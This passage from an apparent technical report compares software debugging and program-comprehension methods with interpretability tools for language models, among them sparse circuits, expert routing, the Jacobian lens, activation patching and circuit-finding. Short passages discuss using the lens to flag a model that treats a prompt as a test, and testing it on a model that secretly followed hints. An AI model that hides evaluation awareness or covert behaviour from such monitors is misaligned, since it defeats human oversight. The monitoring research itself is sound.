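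The most thorough attempt on language models is *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers to predict Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

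To measure the effect, the team chose 20 simple tasks and looked for the smallest set of connections that could perform each one. These sets were about 16 times smaller than in dense models that predicted code equally well. One task, closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, took nine connections. The four main components in that circuit had 41 connections in total, including those nine, so even here most connections led outside the circuit. The team thought this circuit was simple enough to find without knowing the task in advance. They were less hopeful about a circuit for closing nested lists, whose six channels had 283 connections.

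The nested-list circuit did let researchers predict a mistake. The circuit estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, so a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

A small circuit isn't always a real part of the network, though. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that their circuits were smaller. But the same circuit-finding method also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, following a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. Drori blames the method rather than the sparse training, so these models may still be more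 modular even if some of their published circuits are wrong.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models, and had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned translations between the two. Editing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark also changed which type the dense model produced. If this works for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception, researchers might not need to build a fully sparse model.

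Making activations sparse may reduce performance less. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that keeping only the strongest neurons active made them much easier to interpret, and that moderately widening the network could offset the loss in performance. But this makes the variables clearer without dividing the network into modules. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) says that many earlier attempts to train for interpretable activations performed uncompetitively and still allowed some superposition.

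### Do experts have recognisable jobs?

Mixture-of-experts models are the one case where a modular design saves computing power, because each token uses only a few experts. But ordinary training does not require an expert to perform a function that people would recognise.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts do specialise. They compared 12 mixture-of-experts and dense models by testing how well single neurons could detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech. Neurons in experts did better than those in dense models, especially when the model used a smaller share of its experts for each token. The comparison favours experts, because the tests included only tokens that the router had already sent to the expert and matched each concept with the best of many experts. Herbst and colleagues then described whole experts and concluded that experts specialise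 in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, rather than in broad subjects such as biology.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found that experts were more coherent than chance, but each still handled many unrelated things. For each expert in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, they identified the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They then sorted all the features into about 50 topics. If every expert had a single subject, its features would share one topic. On average, the features covered 11.3 topics, compared with about 16.6 for a random selection. In a second model, the average was 10.8.

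Part of the reason may be that engineers penalise uneven routing during training, to keep every expert in use. When a small batch of text covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread tokens on the same subject across many experts. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) similarly concludes that we shouldn't expect routing to match human categories unless training explicitly aims for that.

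The two studies of experts may be compatible. Lasy and colleagues examined which tokens reach an expert, whereas Herbst and colleagues looked for tokens the expert affects strongly. An expert could receive many kinds of token but have a large effect on only a few of them. Either way, a researcher can't learn what a model does with medical text just by examining the medical expert.

### Does a reader need modules if the variables are clear?

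Olah thinks people overrate modules. He says they make a program easier to understand, but that no one could understand it at all without understandable variables. A program written as one giant function might be hard to follow, but the idea of a program whose memory isn't divided into meaningful variables terrifies him. He adds that interpretable features would provide "the ultimate kind of modularity", because a reader could understand each weight separately, as a link between two features.

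Experiments on small programs give his ranking some support. In 1981 Scott Woodfield, Hubert Dunsmore and Vincent Shen gave 48 experienced programmers one of eight versions of the same program, then asked them 20 questions about it. The program was either undivided or divided in one of three ways, with or without comments. The programmers did best when each module combined some data with the operations on it, much as Parnas recommended. The other divisions helped less, so having modules matters less than where their boundaries are. The best boundaries were drawn around the variables, which suggests that a reader has to understand the variables first.

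The ranking is less convincing for large systems. Nobody can read a million lines of code, however clear its variables, so maintainers have to read only the parts they need. That is safe only if the unread code doesn't affect the part they are changing. The selective readers in Littman and colleagues' experiment missed such effects even in a short program. Whether anyone can fully understand a network as large as a language model may depend on whether it has modules.

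The "ultimate" modularity also has a problem, which researchers in the Transformer Circuits Thread call interference weights. Many features share the residual stream, so two features can appear strongly connected in the weights even if they never interact on real text. A reader who trusted every such connection would find links that do nothing useful.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested how many weights people could understand individually. They removed one weight at a time, had a language model write a short rule for when the weight mattered, and checked the rule on new text. They found reliable rules for 15% of the non-zero weights in Gao and colleagues' sparse model and 9.6% in Drori's, but for only 1.5% in Drori's dense version and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. A rule for when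 a weight matters also doesn't fully explain what the weight does. In ordinary networks, reading one weight at a time therefore cannot yet replace finding larger parts.

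## What can be learned by running the system and comparing runs?

When programmers can't tell from the code which part does a job, they can run the program and record what it does. Comparing that record with one from a second run shows where the runs differed, and copying values from one run into the other can show which differences mattered. All these methods have close equivalents for neural networks, where researchers can record or alter any number in the network. The equivalents are weaker wherever the original method depends on a program's branches or crashes.

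### Recording a run

An execution trace lists what a program did, in order, usually as a sequence of function calls. A breakpoint halts the program at a chosen place so a programmer can inspect its memory, as in Yona's Photoshop example.

Traces quickly become too long to read. Cornelissen, Zaidman and van Deursen (2011), in *A Controlled Experiment for Program Comprehension through Trace Visualization*, cite a case in which running C or C++ code for two seconds produced a gigabyte of trace data. Their tool, Extravis, draws a trace in two linked views. One shows the calls in order, and the other arranges the program's parts in a circle and connects those that call each other.

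In a test of Extravis, 34 people, mostly doctoral and master's students, answered questions about Checkstyle, a Java program of about 57,000 lines that checks whether code follows style rules. Half used only Eclipse, an ordinary programming environment. The other half also had Extravis, with traces of two runs containing 31,260 and 17,126 calls. On the six tasks that counted, the Extravis group took 22% less time (an average of 60 minutes versus 77) and scored 43% higher (an average of 17.9 out of 24 versus 12.5).

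The trace helped most with facts spread over many files. For example, one task was to find all the calls between two objects, one of which inherited much of its code from other classes. Eclipse users had to search each of those classes, while the trace listed the calls directly.

The 43% probably overstates the benefit somewhat. Cornelissen and colleagues left out the last two tasks because some people ran out of time, and one of these was the only task on which the Extravis group did clearly worse. In that task, participants had to work out how Checkstyle handles a warning, with no obvious place to start looking in the trace. The Eclipse group had no traces, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from having a trace and how much from visualizing it.

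To record a network's activity, researchers attach hooks to its components. A hook is a short piece of code that saves or changes a component's output as the model runs. The size problem is worse for these recordings than for software traces. Recording the about 459,000 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B over a 1,000-token text produces 459 million numbers, none of which is labeled with a function name.

### Reading activations as words

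One way to make such a recording readable is to translate it into the model's vocabulary. After its last layer, a language model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix that gives every token a score. In 2020 a blogger called nostalgebraist proposed applying this step to the residual stream at earlier layers, as if the model had stopped there. This method, the logit lens, gives a ranked list of tokens for each layer. It assumes that early layers represent a token in the same direction as late layers, which is often untrue.

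Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrected for this with the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each number in one vector changes when someone slightly changes each number in another. For each layer, the team measured how small changes to the residual stream affect the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

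J = average of (change in final vector / change in this layer's vector)
scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h is the activation, W is the model's scoring matrix, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Leaving out J gives the logit lens.

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and W scores "spider" by the first and "the" by the second. At a middle layer the activation is (0, 1), so the logit lens ranks "the" first. If the remaining layers, on average, add twice the second number to the first, then J × h is (2, 1), and the Jacobian lens ranks "spider" first.

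Real models give similar readings. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" to complete, the lens showed "spider" at middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 to calculate. The value 21 topped the ranking first, then 42, and 49 only in the last layers.

The lens can also work like a conditional breakpoint. A researcher looking for signs that a model is treating a prompt as a test can flag every token where the lens scores "fake" above some threshold. This doesn't require a second model to write descriptions, as the natural language autoencoders described earlier do.

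A flag from the lens is only a reason to look more closely. The lens's output is mostly unreadable in about the first third of a model, and in its basic form the lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), which Anthropic requested, predicts that the lens will miss some concepts and report others that aren't there. One commenter on the review tested a released lens on a model that secretly followed hints. The lens raised no false alarms on control inputs. It scored 0.746 at detecting the behaviour, compared with 0.690 for a method that only counted words, a difference too small to meet the standard the commenter had set in advance.

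*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026), by a self-described beginner, found that the Jacobian lens recovered the model's next token less well than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small, and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It fitted the Jacobian lens on at most 150 texts. Recovering the next token doesn't test the main claim about the Jacobian lens, which concerns steps that never appear in the output. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the newer lens is better for every model and purpose.

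Noise in the average causes part of the trouble. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group, and gives little weight to groups that produce poor readings. In their tests, this version revealed intermediate steps more reliably.

### Comparing runs with and without a feature

Norman Wilde and Michael Scully described a simple way to find the code for a feature in 1995. Their method, software reconnaissance, runs some tests that use the feature and some that don't, and records which code each test executes. It then subtracts one set from the other:

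code unique to the feature = code run by any test with it − code run by any test without it

Suppose someone wants to find the code for call forwarding in a telephone exchange.

| Function | Forwarded call | Ordinary call |
|---|---|---|
| read_number | runs | runs |
| check_forwarding | runs | runs |
| redirect | runs | does not run |
| connect | runs | runs |

The subtraction leaves `redirect`, which is a good place to start reading. But it removes `check_forwarding`, which is part of the feature, because that function runs on every call.

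*Chapter 4 Software Reconnaissance* (Le Gear, 2006) reviews about a decade of experience with the method. Fewer, simpler tests tend to work better, and two well-chosen ones can be enough. Existing test suites are often unsuitable because each test uses many features at once. In a comparison on an old Navy program, reconnaissance required much less reading than following dependencies through the code. But reconnaissance can find only features that the user can switch on or off, and it can't find code that always runs.

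In a dense network, nearly everything always runs, so subtracting one list of components from another leaves nothing. Researchers therefore subtract average activations:

direction = average activation with the feature − average activation without it

Suppose two prompts about rabbits give the activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two about other things give (1, 0) and (1, 4). Their averages are (5, 2) and (1, 2), which differ by (4, 0). Comparing only the first prompt of each kind would give (3, 1), where the 1 is an accident of those two prompts. Averaging over many prompts removes such accidents, so the advice to use few tests doesn't apply here. It still helps to change only one thing, because if all the prompts about rabbits were also questions, the direction would partly represent questions.

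Gurnee and colleagues found that most of a direction obtained by subtracting activations may have no effect on the behaviour of interest. They recorded a model's activation after "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each resulting direction into a part made from at most 16 of the lens's word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the direction's variance.

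The team next asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They tried to replace its choice by swapping one concept's direction for another's, scaling all changes to the same size. Swapping the small part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The remainder may matter for other tasks. Comparing the recordings alone could not have shown which part the model used to answer.

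### Copying state from one run into another

Programmers have the same problem when they compare a run that crashes with one that doesn't. Thousands of values in memory may differ, and most of the differences are harmless. *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs* (Zeller, 2002) found the harmful ones by experiment.

His main example was a version of GCC, a widely used C compiler, that crashed on a short program but compiled it correctly once he deleted "+ 1.0". His tool did the following:

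1. It halted both runs at the same point and listed the differences in memory. Midway through the compilation there were 871.
2. It copied some of the differing values from the failing run into the working one, and let that run continue.
3. It recorded a failure if GCC crashed in the same place as before, a pass if GCC finished normally, and "unresolved" if anything else happened.
4. It repeated this with other selections until it had isolated a small difference that caused the crash.

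After 44 tests, the only remaining difference was a node for an addition in the compiler's internal tree. The same method, applied just before the crash, isolated a single pointer that made the tree loop back on itself. The tool could therefore report a chain of causes in which the "+ 1.0" created the addition node, the node led to a loop, and GCC followed the loop until it crashed.

Activation patching does much the same in a network. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" (the clean run) and on "The capital of Italy is" (the corrupted run). She measures the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". This difference is 3.0 in the clean run, which makes "Paris" about 20 times as likely as "Rome", and −1.0 in the corrupted run. She then copies the output of one attention head from the clean run into the corrupted one, and the difference rises to 2.0. The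 patching score is:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 0.75

A score of 0 means the copied activation made no difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Scores can also be negative or above 1. A score of 0.75 doesn't mean the head is responsible for three-quarters of the behaviour. For example, two heads that each supply the name of the country both score 1 if either is enough, but each scores 0 on its own if both are needed.

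The direction of copying matters too. With two interchangeable heads, copying either one from the clean run into the corrupted run restores "Paris", but copying either one from the corrupted run into the clean run changes nothing, because the other head still works. Sumner and Zhang (2013), in *Comparative Causality*, found a related problem in Zeller's approach, which copies only from the failing run into the working one. In 5 of the 15 real bugs they studied, Zeller's approach missed causes that involved code the failing run had skipped. They therefore require a proposed set of causes to work in both directions.

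Small changes can alter a neural network's answer, even though it is a numerical program, a kind Zeller expected his method to struggle with because a large part of memory may jointly determine the result. Gurnee and colleagues took the model that had inferred "spider" and swapped the strengths of two lens directions. If the activation contained 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", they changed it to 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant" and left everything else the same. The model's answer changed from 8 legs to 6. On 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

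Swapping the hidden step worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model computed the animal before the number. This makes it less likely that the first swap worked only because the "spider" direction contains some "8".

Zeller's worry was still partly justified. In a broader test, the team replaced the model's representation of one country, month, animal or number with that of another in 16 kinds of question. The model gave the intended answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the team doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries. They worked worst for numbers, perhaps because the lens doesn't capture how the model represents small numbers.

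Swaps can also show when a reading is misleading because the word in the lens doesn't affect the model's answer. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task was. When asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez after "Spanish" was swapped for "French". But when asked to continue the passage after the same swap, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

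In the opposite case, the model broke lines of text at about the right width without any number appearing in the lens, although it must have been tracking the length in some form. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear in the lens, and swapping them changed its answer. A recording can therefore leave out information the model is using, as well as include information it isn't using.

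### States that no real run produces

When Zeller's tool copied 436 of the 871 differing values into the working run, GCC immediately reported an inconsistent state and stopped. Values from two different runs may be inconsistent with each other. A test that ends in an immediate error is easy to discard, but a program can also continue and do something it did in neither original run.

Sumner and Zhang give a small example:

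```
if y > 1 and z < 6:
    y = 5
else:
    y = y + 1
print y
```

| Run | y at start | z | Branch | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 | else | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | else | 3 |
| First, with y copied from the second | 2 | 3 | if | 5 |

The outputs of the first two runs differ only because y differs. But copying y alone gives 5. The tool gets the target output, 3, only if it also copies z, so it wrongly reports z as a cause. States that mix values from two runs in this way distorted the results for 11 of the 15 real bugs.

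They solved this by restricting which branches the patched run can take. Where both original runs took the same branch, the patched run must take it too. Where only one original run reached a branch point, the patched run must take the same branch as that run. Its own values determine the branch only where the two original runs took different branches. In the example, this forces the program into the `else` branch, and copying y alone now gives 3. With this restriction and a better choice of which values to test, their method found the root cause of 11 of the 15 bugs, while the older method found four. It also took about 2.5 minutes per bug instead of 14.

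The XOR counting network from the start of the report shows that networks have the same problem. When both inputs are 0, its neurons h1 and h2 are both 0. When both inputs are 1, h1 is 2 and h2 is 1. The output, h1 − 2 × h2, is 0 in both cases. Copying only h1 from the second run into the first gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, so the output is 2. No input of any kind can produce that pair, because h2 is always 1 when h1 is 2.

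The network has no branch for a researcher to hold fixed. More importantly, it doesn't stop or report an error when given an impossible state. GCC's error messages let Zeller's tool mark many bad mixtures as unresolved, but a language model turns any activations into probabilities for the next token. A researcher therefore can't tell from a patching score of 0.75 whether it came from a realistic state or an impossible one.

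Interpretability researchers mainly try to make bad mixtures less likely. Early patching experiments often corrupted a prompt by adding random noise to its tokens. In 2023 Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda recommended replacing a word with a similar one, such as one name with another, because noise can put the model in a state that never occurs in practice. Zeller compared two programs that differed only by "+ 1.0" for the same reason.

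Even when both prompts are realistic, mixing activations from their runs can put the model in an unrealistic state. Also in 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Nanda showed that patching along a single direction can activate a pathway that the model wasn't using in either run. This can happen when the direction combines one part that changes with the input but has no effect on the output, and another that can affect the output but normally stays constant. Copying the difference in the first part then also changes the second, so the output changes as predicted even though the explanation is wrong.

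Holding some activations at their original values while changing others is the closest equivalent to Sumner and Zhang's restriction. Gurnee and colleagues estimated the direction for a hidden step from average activations, without using the lens, and split it as before. Swapping the part outside the lens directions still changed the answer in 28% of trials. When they also held the relevant lens directions at their original values, this fell to 6%, so most of the effect had evidently passed through those directions. This is useful evidence about the route the effect took, but holding activations fixed can itself create a combination of activations that never occurs naturally.

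Agreement between different methods therefore matters. In the arithmetic example, directions estimated from average activations influenced the answer at the same layers as the lens directions did. The review requested by Anthropic treated this as reassuring, but warned that errors in a direction do more harm in an intervention than in a reading, because the intervention adds the error to the model's state. It also treated experiments on long outputs as weaker evidence, because a change that merely makes a model less likely to write the word "test" could alter everything it writes afterwards.

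### What have the tests missed?

All these methods show only how the system behaves on the inputs that someone tried. To estimate what they have missed, programmers measure coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests have executed. If the tests for the telephone exchange never forward a call, the coverage report lists `redirect` as unexecuted, and a programmer can read its code or write a test that runs it.

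Coverage is an imperfect guide even in software, because a line can work on one input and fail on another. It is also rarely complete. *Residual Test Coverage Monitoring* points out that testers who release a program with untested code are assuming that users will almost never reach that code. It proposes checking this assumption by monitoring only the untested code while people use the program.

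Coverage is useless for a dense network, because a single test covers almost all of it. Running the XOR network on two inputs of 1 uses every weight and activates both neurons, but doesn't show what the network does when only one input is 1. Looking for unexecuted weights therefore won't reveal behaviour that appears only on rare inputs.

In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed a different measure, neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found that generating tests to increase neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural inputs. Counting combinations of active neurons would be closer to counting paths through a program, but 20 neurons that are each on or off allow more than a million combinations. Many language models also use activation functions smoother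 than ReLU, so their neurons have no clear point at which they switch on.

Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception, because a tester can list the experts that no test has activated. But Lasy and colleagues found that one expert may handle many unrelated topics, so a test that activates it with one topic shows little about what it does with the others.

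## Can program slicing find the parts of a network behind a behaviour?

A coverage report lists the code that ran, but much of that code may not affect the value a programmer is investigating. If an invoice shows the wrong total, she wants to see only the lines that can affect the total. Those lines form a slice, and programmers have had tools for finding slices since about 1980. Interpretability researchers want something similar when they look for a circuit.

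### What a slice contains

Weiser (1981) gave the original definition of a slice in *Program Slicing*. A programmer chooses a variable and a line at which to observe it. A slice is any program she can make by deleting statements from the original without changing the variable's values at that line, for every input on which the original finishes.

Take a short program that prints an invoice:

```
1  read price, count, member
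2  discount = 0
3  items = 0
4  if member: discount = 10
5  items = items + count
6  total = price * count
7  total = total - discount
8  print items, total
```

To slice on `total` at line 8, a tool works backwards. Line 7 computes `total` from its earlier value and `discount`. Line 6 supplies the earlier value. Line 5 changes only `items`, which doesn't affect `total`, so the tool deletes that line. Line 4 may change `discount`, and its condition depends on `member`, so `member` matters too, although no arithmetic uses it. The tool deletes line 3 and keeps lines 2 and 1, so the slice is lines 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7.

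No tool can always find the smallest slice, as Weiser proved in a later paper with the same title, *Program Slicing* (1984). Suppose a line that changes `total` comes after some code that may run forever. The line belongs in the smallest slice only if that code can finish, and no algorithm can decide this for every program. Slicing tools therefore keep every line that might matter. In Weiser's first tests, the slices of a 380-line program still averaged only 100 lines.

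### Do programmers slice in their heads?

Weiser thought experienced programmers already sliced programs without a tool. He asked 21 of them to debug three programs of 75 to 150 lines each, and they found 59 of the 63 bugs. He then showed them fragments of about ten statements, with all the variable names changed, and asked whether each had been in the programs.

The programmers recognised the slice that contained the bug in almost half of the 63 cases. Their recognition of lines that had been next to each other was not significantly better. They did much worse on an irrelevant slice and on a fragment made from every third or fourth statement. The lines of the relevant slice had been scattered through the program, so the programmers had probably put them together mentally while debugging.

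Weiser's experiment removed most of what programmers normally rely on. In *A Retrospective on How Developers Seek, Relate, and Collect Information About Code*, Ko, Myers and colleagues point out that the programs had single-symbol names and no comments, and fitted on a few sheets of paper. Weiser also tested what people remembered, not what they did. In an earlier study, Ko, Myers and colleagues recorded developers fixing and extending a Java drawing program of about 500 lines in a modern programming environment. The developers collected a loose "working set" of code that might be relevant. This set sometimes resembled part of a slice but was rarely a complete or exact slice, and developers with the same task chose different code.

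Both results may be right, because developers who can search for a likely name have less need to trace every dependency. A researcher studying a neural network has no reliable names to search for, so her situation is more like that of Weiser's programmers than Ko's.

### Slices for a single run

The slice of the invoice program is a static slice, because it works for every customer. A dynamic slice only has to work for particular inputs. For a customer who isn't a member, line 4 never changes the discount, so a dynamic slice can leave it out.

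Observation-based slicing doesn't analyse dependencies at all. *ORBS* (Binkley, Gold and colleagues, 2014) introduced a tool that deletes a line, rebuilds the program and runs it again. The tool keeps the deletion if the chosen variable takes the same values as before, and otherwise restores the line. It starts with the last line because it can usually delete a line that defines a variable only after deleting the lines that use it.

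Suppose a non-member buys three items at 4 each, for a total of 12. The tool skips the print statement and first deletes line 7. The total is still 12 because the discount was zero. Deleting line 6 leaves no total, so the tool restores the line. It can then delete lines 5, 4, 3 and 2. Deleting line 1 makes the program fail, so the tool keeps that line.

| Kind of slice | Customer | Lines kept |
|---|---|---|
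| Static | Anyone | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 |
| Dynamic | Non-member | 1, 2, 6, 7 |
| Dynamic | Member | 1, 4, 6, 7 |
| Observation-based | Non-member | 1, 6 |

The last slice is the smallest, but it would overcharge every member.

The main advantage of deletion is that the tool works without any information about the programming language. Binkley and colleagues used it on bash, a widely used command shell written in eight languages, which they believed no existing slicer could handle. Their tool deleted 9,417 of the 10,804 lines in two files, which took 42,793 attempts to build the program and almost six hours.

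### Why static slicing fails on a dense network

A static slice is useful only if some statements can't affect the chosen value. In the invoice program, `items` can't affect `total`, so a slice on `total` can leave it out. But almost everything in a dense network can affect the output. In the XOR counting network, both inputs feed both neurons, and both neurons feed the only output, so slicing on the output deletes nothing. The shared residual stream has much the same effect in a transformer. A slice on the score for "Paris" as the next word could delete the weights that compute other words' scores in the final step, but very few others.

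Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's computation, caused the same trouble in one of the ordinary programs Weiser sliced. Almost all slices of the 15-line routine contained every statement, because every statement affected the product.

Static slicing shows only whether one part can affect another, and in a dense network the answer is nearly always yes. It could still work on a network whose weights are mostly zero, such as the Breakout network that GPT-6 Astra wrote. For dense networks, researchers need to find out how much each part matters and on which inputs, and the two methods that slice particular runs are better examples to follow.

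### Deleting parts of GPT-2

The best-known circuit comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how it completes sentences like "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to". Here the next word should be the indirect object, Mary. Like a slicing tool, they worked backwards from the output. They first found the attention heads that directly raised the score for "Mary", and then the heads that influenced those. Simplified, the circuit works in three steps:

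1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John".
3. The later heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The circuit contained 26 of the model's 144 heads. When the team replaced the other heads' outputs with averages, the model kept 87% of its preference for the right name over the wrong one.

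This took a great deal of work by hand. In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated part of it with a method called ACDC, which tests the connections between components:

1. List the connections, starting at the output and working back to the input.
2. Replace what the next connection carries with its value from another prompt, such as one with different names.
3. Run the network and measure how far its output probabilities are from the original ones.
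4. If the distance has grown by less than a chosen threshold, leave the replacement in place. Otherwise restore the connection.
5. Repeat until every connection has had a test.

This is very close to observation-based slicing, with connections instead of lines. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) note in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that many methods for finding circuits are based on the same greedy loop.

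The loop also has the weakness seen in the invoice example. Suppose a researcher tests the XOR counting network on every pair of inputs except the one where both are 1, and sets deleted neurons to zero. The second neuron is always zero on these inputs, so deleting it doesn't change the output. The resulting circuit is the first neuron alone, which gives 2 instead of 0 when both inputs are 1.

Testing connections one at a time is slow, so later methods consider them together. Edge pruning gives each connection a gate that training can open or close, and penalises open gates. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) uses such gates to simplify small transformers. Attribution methods estimate each connection's importance from how fast the output changes when the connection's value changes slightly, so they delete nothing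 during the search.

### Tracing a single answer

Attribution methods can also produce something like a dynamic slice. In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which show how parts of a model influence one another on a single prompt. The nodes in these graphs were learned features, but Arora and colleagues later built similar graphs from neurons.

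Arora and colleagues run the model on the prompt, then treat several quantities as fixed at their values from that run, including each head's attention to each position and the ratio of each neuron's output to its input. The remaining operations are multiplication by constants and addition, so the final score is a sum of separate contributions. In the XOR counting network, for example, the first neuron contributes 2 and the second −2 when both inputs are 1. When only one input is 1, the first contributes 1 and the second 0.

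The team traced how Llama 3.1 8B answers the two-step question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the total score of the model's five most likely next tokens. This left 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The graph suggested that the model first goes from Dallas to Texas, then combines Texas with the request for a capital to reach Austin.

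They tested this by multiplying the activations of one group at a time. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing each of the other groups, except "state", also changed the top answer as expected. This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step. But people chose the 23 neurons because they made sense, and the other 234 also passed the threshold, so the final picture is closer to one of Ko's working sets than to a slice.

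The connections are also much harder to reduce than the neurons. The grammar test described earlier needed only about 200 neurons, but keeping over 80% of the model's preference for the correct verb took about 100,000 connections.

Fixing the attention leaves out a kind of dependence that Weiser's slices include. His slices contain the conditions that decide whether a statement runs, as with `member` in the invoice program. Attention plays a similar role in a transformer by determining which positions supply information. A graph that treats attention as fixed could show the name movers copying "Mary", but it would miss any effect the earlier heads have by moving attention away from "John".

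### When either of two causes is enough

Redundancy is a particular problem for deletion. Suppose a network outputs 1 if h1 + h2 is at least 1, and both neurons equal 1 on some input.

| Deleted | h1 + h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 1 |
| h1 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Neither neuron seems to matter when tested separately, as with the interchangeable heads in the patching example. ACDC's loop removes whichever neuron comes first in the list and then has to keep the other, so the order of the list determines which neuron it reports as the single cause.

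Binkley and colleagues show the same problem in code. In their example, a and b start at 0, and the program sets each to 1 before dividing 5 by a + b. Only the sign of the result matters later. Deleting either assignment leaves the sign unchanged, but deleting both makes the program divide by zero. Their tool works from the bottom up and deletes the second assignment, while a version that works from the top down deletes the first. An older method, critical slicing, tests each line on its own and then deletes all the lines that seemed unnecessary. In their experiments, 26 of the 37 slices it produced either didn't compile or gave different values.

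Attribution graphs can do better here. With the ratio of output to input fixed at 1/2, each neuron contributes 0.5, so the graph lists both as causes. These figures don't measure the effect of removing either neuron.

Dynamic slicing is less useful for finding a backup that becomes active only when something else fails. Wang and colleagues found such backups in GPT-2. When they removed the name mover heads, the model's preference for the right name fell only slightly, because other heads that had contributed much less before began to do the same job. Programmers write backups deliberately, such as code that tries a second server if the first doesn't answer. A static slice would include the code for the second server, but a dynamic slice of a run in which the first server answered could leave it out.

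In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found a similar effect in a larger language model, where later layers partly made up for a layer the team had removed. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda later traced some of this self-repair to a step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size, so self-repair doesn't need dedicated backup parts. Suppose two components write 3 and 4 into separate coordinates of the stream. The resulting vector has length 5, so dividing by the length gives 0.6 and 0.8. Without the first component, the second value rises from 0.8 to 1, although the second component still writes 4.

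Self-repair makes a deleted part look less important than it was in the original run. Researchers can look for missed backups by running the reverse test, which deletes the circuit and keeps the rest. Arora and colleagues calculate both tests with the same formula:

score = (result with some parts deleted − result with all parts deleted) / (result of the full model − result with all parts deleted)

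Deleting everything outside the circuit gives the faithfulness score described earlier. Deleting the circuit itself gives what they call completeness, which should be 0. In the small example, a circuit containing only h1 has perfect faithfulness, because the output is still 1 without h2. But the output is also 1 without h1, so completeness is 1 instead of 0, which shows that something else can do h1's job.

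### How good are the circuits?

Researchers have built benchmarks to compare methods for finding circuits. InterpBench contains small networks trained to carry out known computations, so each has a reference circuit. *MIB* (2025), by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, also uses ordinary language models. Attribution methods did well on it, and Arora and colleagues report that theirs did best. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, then improved faithfulness on several tasks, mainly by changing how they selected connections. For example, they looked for connections whose estimated importance stayed consistent when they resampled the data, and they replaced greedy selection with an optimisation method.

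Whether a higher score means a better circuit depends partly on what "deleting" a component means. Programmers can delete a line and still have a complete program, but the rest of a network needs numbers from every component, so researchers must substitute something for the deleted component's output. They may use zero, the component's average output over many prompts, or its output on another prompt (called resampling). If a neuron always outputs 5 and later layers depend on that value, replacing it with zero does damage, while replacing it with its average changes nothing.

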